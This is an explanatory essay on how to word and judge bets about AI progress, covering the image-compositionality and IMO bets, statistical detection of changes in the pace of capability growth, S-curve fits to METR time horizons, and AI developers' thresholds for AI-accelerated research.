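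Describing two standards can make an opinion less arbitrary. *Hurtling through 2026* describes a low-end and a high-end version of each task. For games, the high-end version is a text adventure, made from a one-paragraph prompt, that has ten hours of play and is as good as a named existing game. The writer also asks two AI models, Sol and Fable, whether each standard has been met. The writer still decides, but readers can see the comparison and disagree with it.

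### A victory claimed three years early

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, made a $100 bet with a commenter called Vitor about compositionality in image generators, meaning their ability to combine the parts of a description correctly. Generators such as DALL-E 2 were bad at this. When the prompt described an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, DALL-E 2 often put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected such problems to disappear soon, but Vitor thought solving them might take AI as capable as a human.

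They agreed to test the best image model available on 1 June 2025 with five prompts:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of the astronaut and the fox
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

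The model would produce ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten was right in every detail. If the two men disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had succeeded on three of the five prompts. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. He counted a robot in a little hat as a farmer because, he argued, the switch to robots had made the prompt harder.

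Many readers objected. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, asked ten of its workers to check the images. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. The workers split five to five over the llama, because some thought the "bell" was a globe or was not attached to the tail. None thought any robot looked like a farmer. Surge AI concluded that the bet was still unresolved, and Alexander agreed to wait.

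| Date | Model | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 according to Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 according to Alexander, and Gwern agreed that he had won |

Forecasters misjudged how strict the judge would be as well as how fast models would improve. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), they gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen, the judge, in 2023, but none did. In December 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five, one more than Alexander did. Either score would have been enough to win, but Alexander could no longer reach Chen, so he let the bet run its full length.

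Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that, in the final test, ChatGPT 4o got all five pictures right on the first attempt. Gwern still had to decide whether the basketball was red, and he accepted it because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

The terms set the test for June 2025, so an earlier result could settle the bet only if both sides agreed. An early success was still informative, since a model that passed in 2022 would probably be available in 2025. But Alexander changed the prompts and then graded the result himself, almost three years before the bet was due to end.

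Allowing ten attempts per prompt also made the bet much easier to win than it seemed. A model that gets 20% of its images right on every prompt has a 6% chance of passing at least three prompts with one image each, but a 99% chance with ten. Vitor had accepted a test of whether a model could get a scene right at least once in ten tries, which is a much lower standard than usually getting it right.

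### What "before the IMO" meant

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent writers on AI risk, compared their expectations for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano recorded the terms of their bet three months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under human time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

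They bet credit as forecasters, not money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had (log₂(16/8) = 1). If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit (log₂(92/84) = 0.13). Both men thought failure likely, so it would have been weak evidence of which was the better forecaster.

Christiano wrote of an AI "built before the IMO", while Yudkowsky wrote of the "technical capability" existing by the end of 2025. The difference mattered to traders on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve to Yes if either man acknowledged a success.

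Early in 2025 the trader AdamK suggested giving the new model o3-mini the problems from the 2024 contest. If it won gold without having seen them before, he argued, the capability existed and the bet was over, at least in spirit. Eric Neyman replied that o3-mini couldn't count because it was built after the 2024 contest. Another trader pointed out that solutions appear online almost immediately, so any model built after July 2025 might have seen the answers to that year's problems. Christiano told traders on Manifold that he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

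Before the contest he also posted a clarification. "Built" meant that the software and computers existed and somebody had chosen the settings for the attempt. A company could not run a hundred systems and report whichever won, unless the systems shared its computing power and an automatic rule chose between them. The time limit was four and a half hours for each day's three problems. He would generally trust a company that made its attempt within a week of the contest, but would grow more suspicious after that.

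In July 2025 OpenAI announced a score of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for gold and the same as Google's certified result. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that OpenAI had three former medallists mark its answers instead of the contest's own graders. Terence Tao declined to comment on any result whose method had not been disclosed in advance. He explained that the contest would be much easier if contestants had days per problem, worked as a team, or let a coach submit only the best of six answers. Christiano accepted the result, and the market resolved to Yes.

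The result satisfied both wordings, so the argument over them never had to be settled. The difference would have mattered if the first gold had come in November, on problems that were already public. Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky could reasonably have claimed victory in that case, but that the two would not have been predicting the same event.

Other bets on the same contest had different rules. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* required a report within a month, which avoids most of the argument about leaked answers. A market shown in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* depended on two named sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize. The last listed trades priced Yes at a tenth of a cent, although two companies had reached the gold-medal standard, so someone who bet on Yes after reading only the title could have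 lost their whole stake.

### When the letter and the spirit differ

Marcus agreed that Alexander had won his bet but called the bet stupid. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he objected to the claim that AI had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data. He asked ChatGPT 4o for an image of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row.

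Alexander's article includes a similar failure, on a prompt that combined most of the old elements in one picture. He replied that AI and people differ here by degree, since people also lose track of long instructions. The bet could not test this claim, though it may be right. New prompts of the same kind, written by Vitor on the last day, would have been a better test and would have ruled out leaked answers.

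The olympiad result has a similar weakness. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder. In 2022, Christiano had already called the bet mainly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He also said that if he lost, he would raise his estimate of the chance of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. Writing this down beforehand makes it harder for either side to exaggerate or dismiss the result.

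Barnett did the opposite of Alexander and conceded to his opponents before the deadline, instead of hoping to win because of a gap in the published results. But he did not accept that his general view had been refuted. He still expected a long delay between good benchmark scores and large economic effects, and his median date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved only from about 2070 to 2047.

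### Betting on revenue instead

Money seems to offer a way round these problems, because companies publish audited figures. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed on three financial tests. This Marcus is an experienced market trader, not Gary Marcus. Remmelt wins $25,000 if at least two of the following are true by the end of 2026, and otherwise pays the trader $5,000:

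- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's revenue from data centres falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

Remmelt has almost certainly lost the bet. By spring 2026 OpenAI was earning over $25 billion a year and Anthropic about $19–20 billion, according to the scorecard of Aschenbrenner's forecasts.

The result is weak evidence of whether AI is improving. Both men expected AI to develop more gradually than forecasters of "AGI 2027" did, but they took opposite sides because they disagreed about whether customers and investors would keep paying. Revenue can grow for years after models stop improving, as more people learn to use the existing ones, and it can fall while models improve if competition pushes prices close to zero.

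The tests did not match Remmelt's idea of a crash. He thought investment was most likely to collapse and that subscriptions might hold up, in which case he would be right about the crash but lose the bet. He and the trader had considered measuring investment directly, but every option had a flaw. A single huge deal could distort the total, a company could raise a small extra sum for its own reasons, and executives might refuse to sell shares at a lower price. The trader thought he would lose mainly if one of the companies collapsed through fraud or internal turmoil rather than a general crash.

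### What odds reveal and hide

A bettor who risks R to win W makes money on average only if the chance of winning is more than R/(R + W).

| Bettor | Risks | To win | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage, on eight of ten tasks | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% |
| The person who took the 2030 offer from Barnett and Besiroglu | $1,500 | $500 | 75% |
| Alexander, on the five prompts | $100 | $100 | 50% |
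| Remmelt, on a crash | $5,000 | $25,000 | 17% |

These figures are only minimums. Remmelt put his chance of winning at about 25%, and the trader put it at about 4%, so both expected to gain. Remmelt later lowered his estimate to one in eight, which gave him an expected loss of $1,250, but he kept to the deal.

A bettor may accept a bet they expect to lose if the odds are good enough. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because the odds only required a 25% chance of winning. Several readers pointed out that the original writer on LessWrong could have refused the offer without being inconsistent, since the writer had claimed a 30% chance of danger and would have needed to be over 75% sure of two events to accept.

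Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus' beliefs from their odds. Someone would gladly risk $2,000 to win $20,000 whether they were certain of winning or saw only a 10% chance. Both men also promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result only determines who chooses the charities. Forecasters were much less confident than Brundage. In early 2025, the average forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* was a 17% chance that he would win.

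The odds alone don't show whether a long bet is worth making. Winning $500 on $1,500 after almost eight years is a return of under 4% a year, so someone who fully expected to win might still prefer a savings account. Someone who expects a catastrophe has little use for money paid after it. For this reason, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky in advance in their bet on the end of the world, and Yudkowsky must repay him with a profit if the world still exists in 2030.

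### A model wording for one year

In the bet below, an optimist bets that AI will make significant progress in 2027, and a sceptic bets that it won't. Each clause is in italics, followed by the reason for it.

1. *The best AI model of 2027 will be significantly better than the best of 2026. "Significantly better" means that it passes both the index test and the work test.* This keeps either side from appealing to another meaning of "significant" once they know the results.

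2. *Index test: the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 31 December 2027 is at least 7 points above the highest on 31 December 2026. Both scores come from the same version of the index.* Seven points is half the recent yearly pace. It is also larger than the usual uncertainty in comparing two models, which is about 4 points. Naming one version prevents a revision of the index from deciding the bet.

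3. *Work test: the best model of 2027 completes at least 15 more of 100 private tasks than the best model of 2026. The tasks come from four unrelated fields, and neither side shows them to a developer.* This covers the case in which scores rise but wider ability does not. Suppose the new model completes 20 tasks that the old one failed and fails 5 that the old one completed. The gain is 15 tasks, with a margin of error of about 9, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

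4. *Each model gets one attempt per task, no human help and up to $10 of computing. Graders see the work of both models in random order, without knowing which produced it.* Alexander's ten images per prompt show how much repeated attempts can help. Keeping the old model's answers and grading them alongside the new ones prevents graders from becoming stricter as they get used to better AI. Two models would cost at most $2,000 in computing.

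5. *A model counts for a year if the public could use it by 31 December of that year. Results count if they appear within three months of that date.* This avoids the olympiad argument about when a model was "built". It excludes models that companies keep to themselves, which neither side could test, and allows time to measure a model that comes out in late December.

6. *If the new model passes both tests, the optimist wins. If it fails both, the sceptic wins. If it passes only one, each side keeps its money.* A split result means that the letter and the spirit have come apart, and neither side deserves to win on half the evidence. It also changes the meaning of the odds. If the optimist risks $300 to win $100, a win for the optimist has to be at least three times as likely as a win for the sceptic, leaving draws aside.

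7. *If Epoch AI stops publishing the index or says that it can no longer separate the best models, the work test decides alone. If that test is also unusable, the bet is void.* Without this clause, the sceptic could win just because a measure had failed.

8. *A deliberate pause by AI companies does not void the bet.* One person who offered to take Barnett and Besiroglu's bet wanted the opposite rule. Another reader then asked whether OpenAI had already triggered it by testing GPT-4 for months before release, and nobody was sure. This bet is about whether available AI improves, whatever the reason.

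9. *A named person with no stake in the result will judge the bet, and a named substitute will take over if necessary. The judge decides only what these clauses leave open, and rules by 30 April 2028.* Ren and Khoja do something similar in a forecast about AI writing a first-rate paper in number theory, for which they name Daniel Litt as judge and limit the computing budget to $100,000. A substitute is worth having even for a short bet, since Alexander lost touch with his grader when he needed him.

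10. *Before signing, each side writes down what it will believe if it loses.* This has no effect on who gets paid. It gives both sides something to compare with what they say afterwards, as Christiano's note did in 2022.

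## How soon a slowdown shows in the data

Investors and governments want to know about a slowdown as soon as the data can show one, without waiting for a prediction's deadline. On a chart of capability over time, a slowdown is a drop in slope, and statisticians call the date when the slope changes a breakpoint. Every new score changes the slope of the fitted line a little, so the practical problem is how many scores it takes to tell a real breakpoint from chance.

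### Testing a detector on invented models

Ho and colleagues tested their detection program on simulated models, because nobody knows the true date of a change in real ones. They invented models whose capability rose steadily until a chosen date, then two, four or eight times as fast, and 30 benchmarks whose difficulty kept rising at the old pace. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and gave the program only the scores. The program estimated the models' capabilities as it does for the real index, then fitted two connected straight lines to the leading models, choosing the breakpoint that fitted best. It reported a speed-up if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

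With moderate noise, it found a doubled pace within two to three months when every model sped up. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did. Noise mattered most. Raising it eightfold, from half the baseline level to four times the baseline level, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the speed-up made surprisingly little difference.

The program also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on data in which the pace never changed, it reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If the pace had doubled in 10 cases out of 100 and the program caught all 10, it would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate,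 not as proof.

### The speed-up of 2024

On real data, the same program put a breakpoint in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 afterwards (about 8 and 16 points a year on the public index). That is a 1.95-fold increase, just short of the ratio of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set for reporting a speed-up, so their rule, applied strictly, would have missed it. When they included models from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7.

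Other evidence supports a change of pace that year, but not its exact date. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, six months after the break in the index. People usually credit the speedup to the first reasoning models, which appeared in September. The break in the index may come earlier because the trend was fitted with two connected lines. Such lines cannot jump, so a sudden rise in September can move the best-fitting bend back to the spring.

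People also took much longer than three months to notice the acceleration. METR raised the possibility of a faster trend in March 2025, eleven months after the April 2024 breakpoint, and the paper by Ho and colleagues came out in December 2025. The index did not exist in 2024, so nobody could have run the detector then. Someone who checked the index after every release would notice a change sooner.

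Noise and false alarms also affect the detection of a slowdown, which would probably take longer than two to three months. Halving the pace changes the slope by only 50%, compared with 100% for doubling it, so there is less change to detect. A slower pace also produces fewer new record-holders, so evidence arrives more slowly. Ho and colleagues did not simulate a slowdown.

A trend can also speed up or slow down when no company has changed its pace. Todd gives the example of revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Similarly, if the fastest-improving AI developer took the lead and then dropped out, the capability record would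 rise faster and then slow down again, even though the developer's rivals improved steadily throughout.

### How long a halved pace takes to show

A short calculation gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose the index has been rising by 15 points a year, developers release eight frontier models a year, and a typical score lies 2 points above or below the trend. The uncertainty in a slope measured since the slowdown began is then about:

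standard error = σ√12 / (T√n)

- **σ** is the scatter, here 2 points.
- **T** is the time since the slowdown began, in years.
- **n** is the number of frontier models released in that time.

The √12 comes from spreading the releases evenly over the period. After nine months there are six models, so the standard error is 2 × 3.46 / (0.75 × 2.45), or about 3.8 points a year. By a common convention, a difference counts as real once it reaches two standard errors. Two standard errors here are about 7.5 points a year, which is the difference between the old pace and half of it.

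| Change of pace | Scatter | Time to reach two standard errors | Models released by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop (15 to 0 points a year) | 2 points | 6 months | 4 |
| Halved (15 to 7.5) | 2 points | 9 months | 6 |
| Halved (15 to 7.5) | 4 points | 14 months | 10 |
| Down by a quarter (15 to 11.25) | 2 points | 14 months | 10 |

Both levels of scatter are realistic. Epoch AI gives GPT-4o a 90% interval of 124.2 to 130.7, which corresponds to a standard error of about 2 points. The interval for the December 2024 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash is 124.3 to 136.9, which corresponds to a standard error of nearly 4 points.

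The formula implies that eight times the noise makes detection take four times as long (8^(2/3) = 4), very close to the 4.1 times that Ho and colleagues found in their simulations. It also implies that a larger change shows up much sooner, but in the simulations a larger change showed up hardly any sooner.

The most important assumption is that the analyst knows the old pace exactly. If the analyst estimates it from one year of data, with eight models, the uncertainty in that estimate raises the wait to detect a halving from 9 months to 11. With six months of data, a halving never reaches two standard errors. This is a problem for anyone who thinks progress sped up in late 2025, because there is only about a year of the faster trend to compare a slowdown with.

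Four other conditions affect the answer:

- Nine months gives only an even chance of detection, because the measured slope is as likely to come out above its true value as below it. For a 90% chance, the wait is between 12 and 13 months.
- The errors must be independent. If all the new models take the same nearly saturated tests, their scores may all be too low together, and adding more models will not help.
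- The start date must be fixed in advance. An analyst who searches for the date with the biggest change of slope will usually find something, which is one way to get false alarms.
- The formula compares only slopes. An analyst who also knew exactly where the old line stood when the slowdown began could measure how far the new scores fell below it, and would detect a halving in about six months.

Testing also adds a delay, because METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and often takes much longer to publish the result. Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, and METR published the model's time horizon on 3 February 2026, eleven weeks later.

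### A plateau on a chart of records

Many charts of AI progress include only models that set a record. If progress stops completely, no new model qualifies, so the chart gets no new points. The fitted line keeps its upward slope and ends at the last record, and a reader could easily assume that nobody had updated the chart.

A lucky score can also delay the next record. If a model scores 3 points too high by chance, the next record-holder has to beat that inflated score. When scores rise by 15 points a year, ordinary progress makes up the 3 points in about two and a half months. At half that pace it takes nearly five months, so a slowdown lengthens the delays that lucky scores cause.

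Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared its data in four ways to check for such effects:

- only the models that set a record
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record
- the best score so far, repeated for every day until a new record
- a straight line from each record to the next, with a value for every day

The numbered releases are the most useful for finding a slowdown, because a disappointing model stays in the data. Repeating the best score every day shows a complete halt in progress as a flat line, but it also turns a handful of measurements into 365 numbers a year. Using all 365 in the slope formula instead of the eight actual measurements would make the result seem almost seven times as precise as it is.

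### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's comparison, published in April 2026, covered four measures: Epoch AI's own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics tests, and an index based on the machine-learning test WeirdML V2. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It tested each curve on data that had not been used to fit it, so a flexible curve could not win merely by matching past fluctuations. It fitted the curve to the early results, checked the predictions for the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process.

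Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the data best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit about as well on particular measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line fit its results best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on such conditions. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, so the speed-up may have been weaker in other kinds of work.

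The study is better evidence that progress sped up than that it didn't slow down later. Six of the eight curves can only keep a constant pace or accelerate. The other two, the pair of lines and a line with a breakpoint, could have shown a slower pace after the change, but none of the eight levelled off towards a ceiling.

The jump at the start of the reasoning line could also cause a false alarm later. Suppose capability normally rises by 12 points a year on an index, and a new method adds 7 points once. The index rises by 19 points that year and 12 the next. The annual gain falls by 37% although the normal pace has not changed, so anyone who uses the year of the jump as the baseline will report a slowdown.

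### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

Some sceptics expect AI progress to follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. The usual formula for a time horizon h that follows such a curve is:

h = K / (1 + 2^((m − t)/d))

K is the ceiling, t is the date, m is the date of the turning point, and d is the doubling time at the start. At the turning point, the horizon is half the ceiling and its growth in hours is fastest. Long before that date, the power of 2 is so large that the 1 added to it hardly matters, so the horizon is approximately K × 2^((t − m)/d), an exponential that doubles every d months.

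The table assumes a ceiling of 100 hours and a doubling time of four months.

| Date | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months before the turning point | 1.54 hours | 1.56 hours |
| 12 months before | 11.1 hours | 12.5 hours |
| 4 months before | 33 hours | 50 hours |
| Turning point | 50 hours | 100 hours |
| 8 months after | 80 hours | 400 hours |

A year before the turning point, the S-curve is only 11% below the exponential. Even at the turning point it is one doubling behind, which could be mistaken for a four-month delay. The interval Cotra reported for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, covers more than three and a half doublings.

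The ceiling is also very hard to estimate from early data. If the ceiling were 200 hours and the turning point came four months later, the first figure in the table would be 1.55 hours instead of 1.54. METR says it did not fit an S-curve to its results partly because small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings.

### The turning point of June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data on the 15 models that led the field between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025. The researchers argued that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth, but did not claim to have proved that AI was levelling off.

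Ge and colleagues' result depends heavily on how they fitted the curve. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a 10% error counts equally for weak and strong models. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, which gave the few most recent models far more influence than all the earlier ones. Their curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but only theirs was fitted to minimise that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are unfair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

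Later measurements offer a better test. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the turning point. Grok 4, released a month after the supposed turning point, had a time horizon of 110 minutes, which puts the ceiling at roughly 220 minutes. METR published a figure of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval is well above 220 minutes. The simple S-curve with a turning point in June 2025 was therefore wrong, though one with a later turning point and a higher ceiling could still be right.

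The paper's second model is harder to test. It treats a model's time horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying model and one for its reasoning. The first curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and Ge and colleagues expected the second to reach its own on 6 June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so no earlier measurement could distinguish the two forecasts. It also assumes that there will be no new breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they leave it to others to judge whether that is likely.

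METR's tasks stopped producing reliable measurements shortly before the two forecasts were due to separate. In January 2026 METR (2026) wrote that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. It issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. By August it still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is within the reliable range, but much of the later progress is not.

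METR's update of 20 November partly filled the gap. According to Newsroom America, it added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. METR still found exponential growth in some abilities, which is evidence against a general plateau in the summer of 2026. But the lengths of the new tasks are estimates, and progress in other abilities could have slowed. Models still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, for example.

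Naam, however, found that the 80% time horizon for work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. But with the scatter and release rate in the worked example, four months would be too short to confirm even a complete halt in growth.

### When a change of pace triggers a safety rule

AI developers have their own reason to measure the pace of progress, because progress could speed up if AI does more of the research that improves AI, leaving less time to prepare for dangerous abilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules that three companies had adopted for this case.

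| Company | Change of pace that triggers the rule |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company observes or expects twice the progress it would expect without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause |
| OpenAI | A model brings about an advance like that from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and the pace lasts for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Use of a model makes progress accelerate "substantially" from historical rates |

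Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports, however, that the private version described an overall speed-up of more than 2 as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold in Anthropic's rule.

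METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data. They concluded in November that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

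The main interval excludes 1, so on that analysis the pace had clearly changed. But it includes 2, so a year of data was not enough to tell whether the pace had doubled. If the old pace was 16 points a year, the difference between 1.9 and 2 times that pace is only 1.6 points a year. With the scatter and release rate in the worked example, that difference would take about two years to reach two standard errors, and by then the pace would probably have changed again.

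The choice of models also mattered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace, could explain the data from the public models alone. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, which in his view made that explanation untenable. People outside the company could not have checked this.

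A doubled pace also doesn't necessarily meet Anthropic's rule, which compares progress with what would have happened without significant help from AI. METR's tentative estimate is that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old one, so AI would have multiplied progress by about 1.6, which is less than 2. But AI may already have been helping during the baseline period, in which case 1.6 is too low.

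Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Based on the assessment, Cotra, who works at METR, thought the threshold had already been crossed. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The words "or expects" allowed it to decide this before measurements could settle the question, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

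In July, Anterola and colleagues proposed a common rule that depends only on observed scores. It would apply when a model caused progress to run at five times the company's earlier trend for at least three months. They chose these numbers to reconcile the existing rules. Three months at five times the earlier pace adds four extra quarters' worth of progress, the same as a year at double the pace.

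They tried the rule on Claude Mythos, using scores they read from a chart in Anthropic's documents:

1. Opus 4.5 scored 145, and Mythos scored 161 when it appeared 134 days later. That is a pace of 43.6 points a year.
2. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score had risen from 122 to 138 in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year.
3. The first pace is 2.66 times the second, well below 5.

Each pace is estimated from only two models. If each score could be off by 2 points, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 4. We can still conclude that Mythos did not trigger the common rule, but the range is too wide to tell whether the pace had doubled.

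The rules are also equivalent only in total gain. A company that doubled its pace and kept it there for ten years would never trigger the common rule, because it would never reach five times the trend. Anterola and colleagues present the rule as a minimum that companies are free to make stricter.

They also insist on a fixed baseline. If the baseline moved forward each year, a company could accelerate continuously without breaking its recent trend. A moving baseline could also hide a gradual slowdown. If the pace fell by 20% a year, no single year would look dramatically different from the one before, but after three years the pace would be about half the original.

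A rule for slowdowns could not simply reverse the rule for speed-ups. A company improving at 15 points a year should gain 3.75 points in three months. Five times that gain is 18.75 points, far more than errors of 2 points in each score could produce by chance. But a fifth of the expected gain is 0.75 points, and with the same errors, a company whose pace had not changed would appear to gain less than that about one time in seven.

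## How long a plateau prediction stays open

Many people who predict a plateau mean that no major breakthrough will arrive for some time, and they make no claim about slopes. How long such a prediction stays open depends mainly on the prior, which is the probability of a plateau that a forecaster starts with, and the arrival rate, which is the average number of qualifying breakthroughs per unit of time if progress continues. A breakthrough qualifies if it meets the resolution criteria.

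### What a silent year is worth

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI has just reached a plateau, meaning that no more qualifying breakthroughs will arrive. If progress continues instead, breakthroughs arrive at random times, one every six months on average. In that case, the chance of seeing none in t months is e^(−t/6).

Silence is certain on a plateau and ever less likely otherwise, so each quiet month raises the odds of a plateau. Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

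odds of a plateau after t months of silence = prior odds × e^(t/6)

The prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43 to 1. After 12 months, they have grown by a factor of e^(12/6), or 7.39, to 3.17 to 1, which is a probability of 76%.

| Months without a breakthrough | Chance of this if progress continues | Probability of a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% |
| 3 | 61% | 41% |
| 6 | 37% | 54% |
| 12 | 14% | 76% |
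| 18 | 5% | 90% |
| 24 | 2% | 96% |

The probability passes 95% after about 23 months. A false plateau claim usually fails much sooner. If progress continues, the first breakthrough has a 50% chance of arriving within about four months (6 × ln 2).

People who start with different prior probabilities for a plateau can still disagree after a year without significant progress. Someone who started at 50% is at 88%, while someone who started at 10% is only at 45%. After a second such year they are at 98% and 86%, so they mostly agree.

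The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the arrival rate. Suppose the average gap between breakthroughs could be either 3 months or 12, with equal probability. A year without a breakthrough might then just mean that the average gap is 12 months. The probability of a plateau would be only 69% after that year, and would take 37 months to reach 95% instead of 23. More regular breakthroughs would have the opposite effect. If a wait of twice the average happened 4% of the time instead of 14%, a year without a breakthrough would raise the probability of a plateau to 91%.

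A long gap between records can wrongly suggest a plateau. GPT-4 held the top score on Epoch AI's index for eleven and a half months. A forecaster who put the chance of a plateau at 30% in March 2023, and otherwise expected a new record every six months on average, would have raised that chance to 74% just before the next record.

### Choosing a deadline

The probability of a plateau never reaches 100%, so a bet needs a deadline. If no breakthrough has come after D months, the judge rules for the plateau. With the same prior and arrival rate, the average time to a ruling is:

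expected time = 0.3 × D + 0.7 × 6 × (1 − e^(−D/6))

The first part covers a real plateau, which always lasts until the deadline. The second part is the average wait for a breakthrough, cut off at the deadline.

| Deadline | Expected time to a ruling | Rulings for the plateau that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.5 months | 46% |
| 12 months | 7 months | 24% |
| 24 months | 11 months | 4% |
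| 36 months | 15 months | Under 1% |

A ruling is wrong here if progress was continuing and the next breakthrough was late. The sceptic still deserves the money, because the bet was only on whether a breakthrough would arrive in time. But with a 12-month deadline, anyone who concluded that AI had reached a plateau would be wrong about one time in four.

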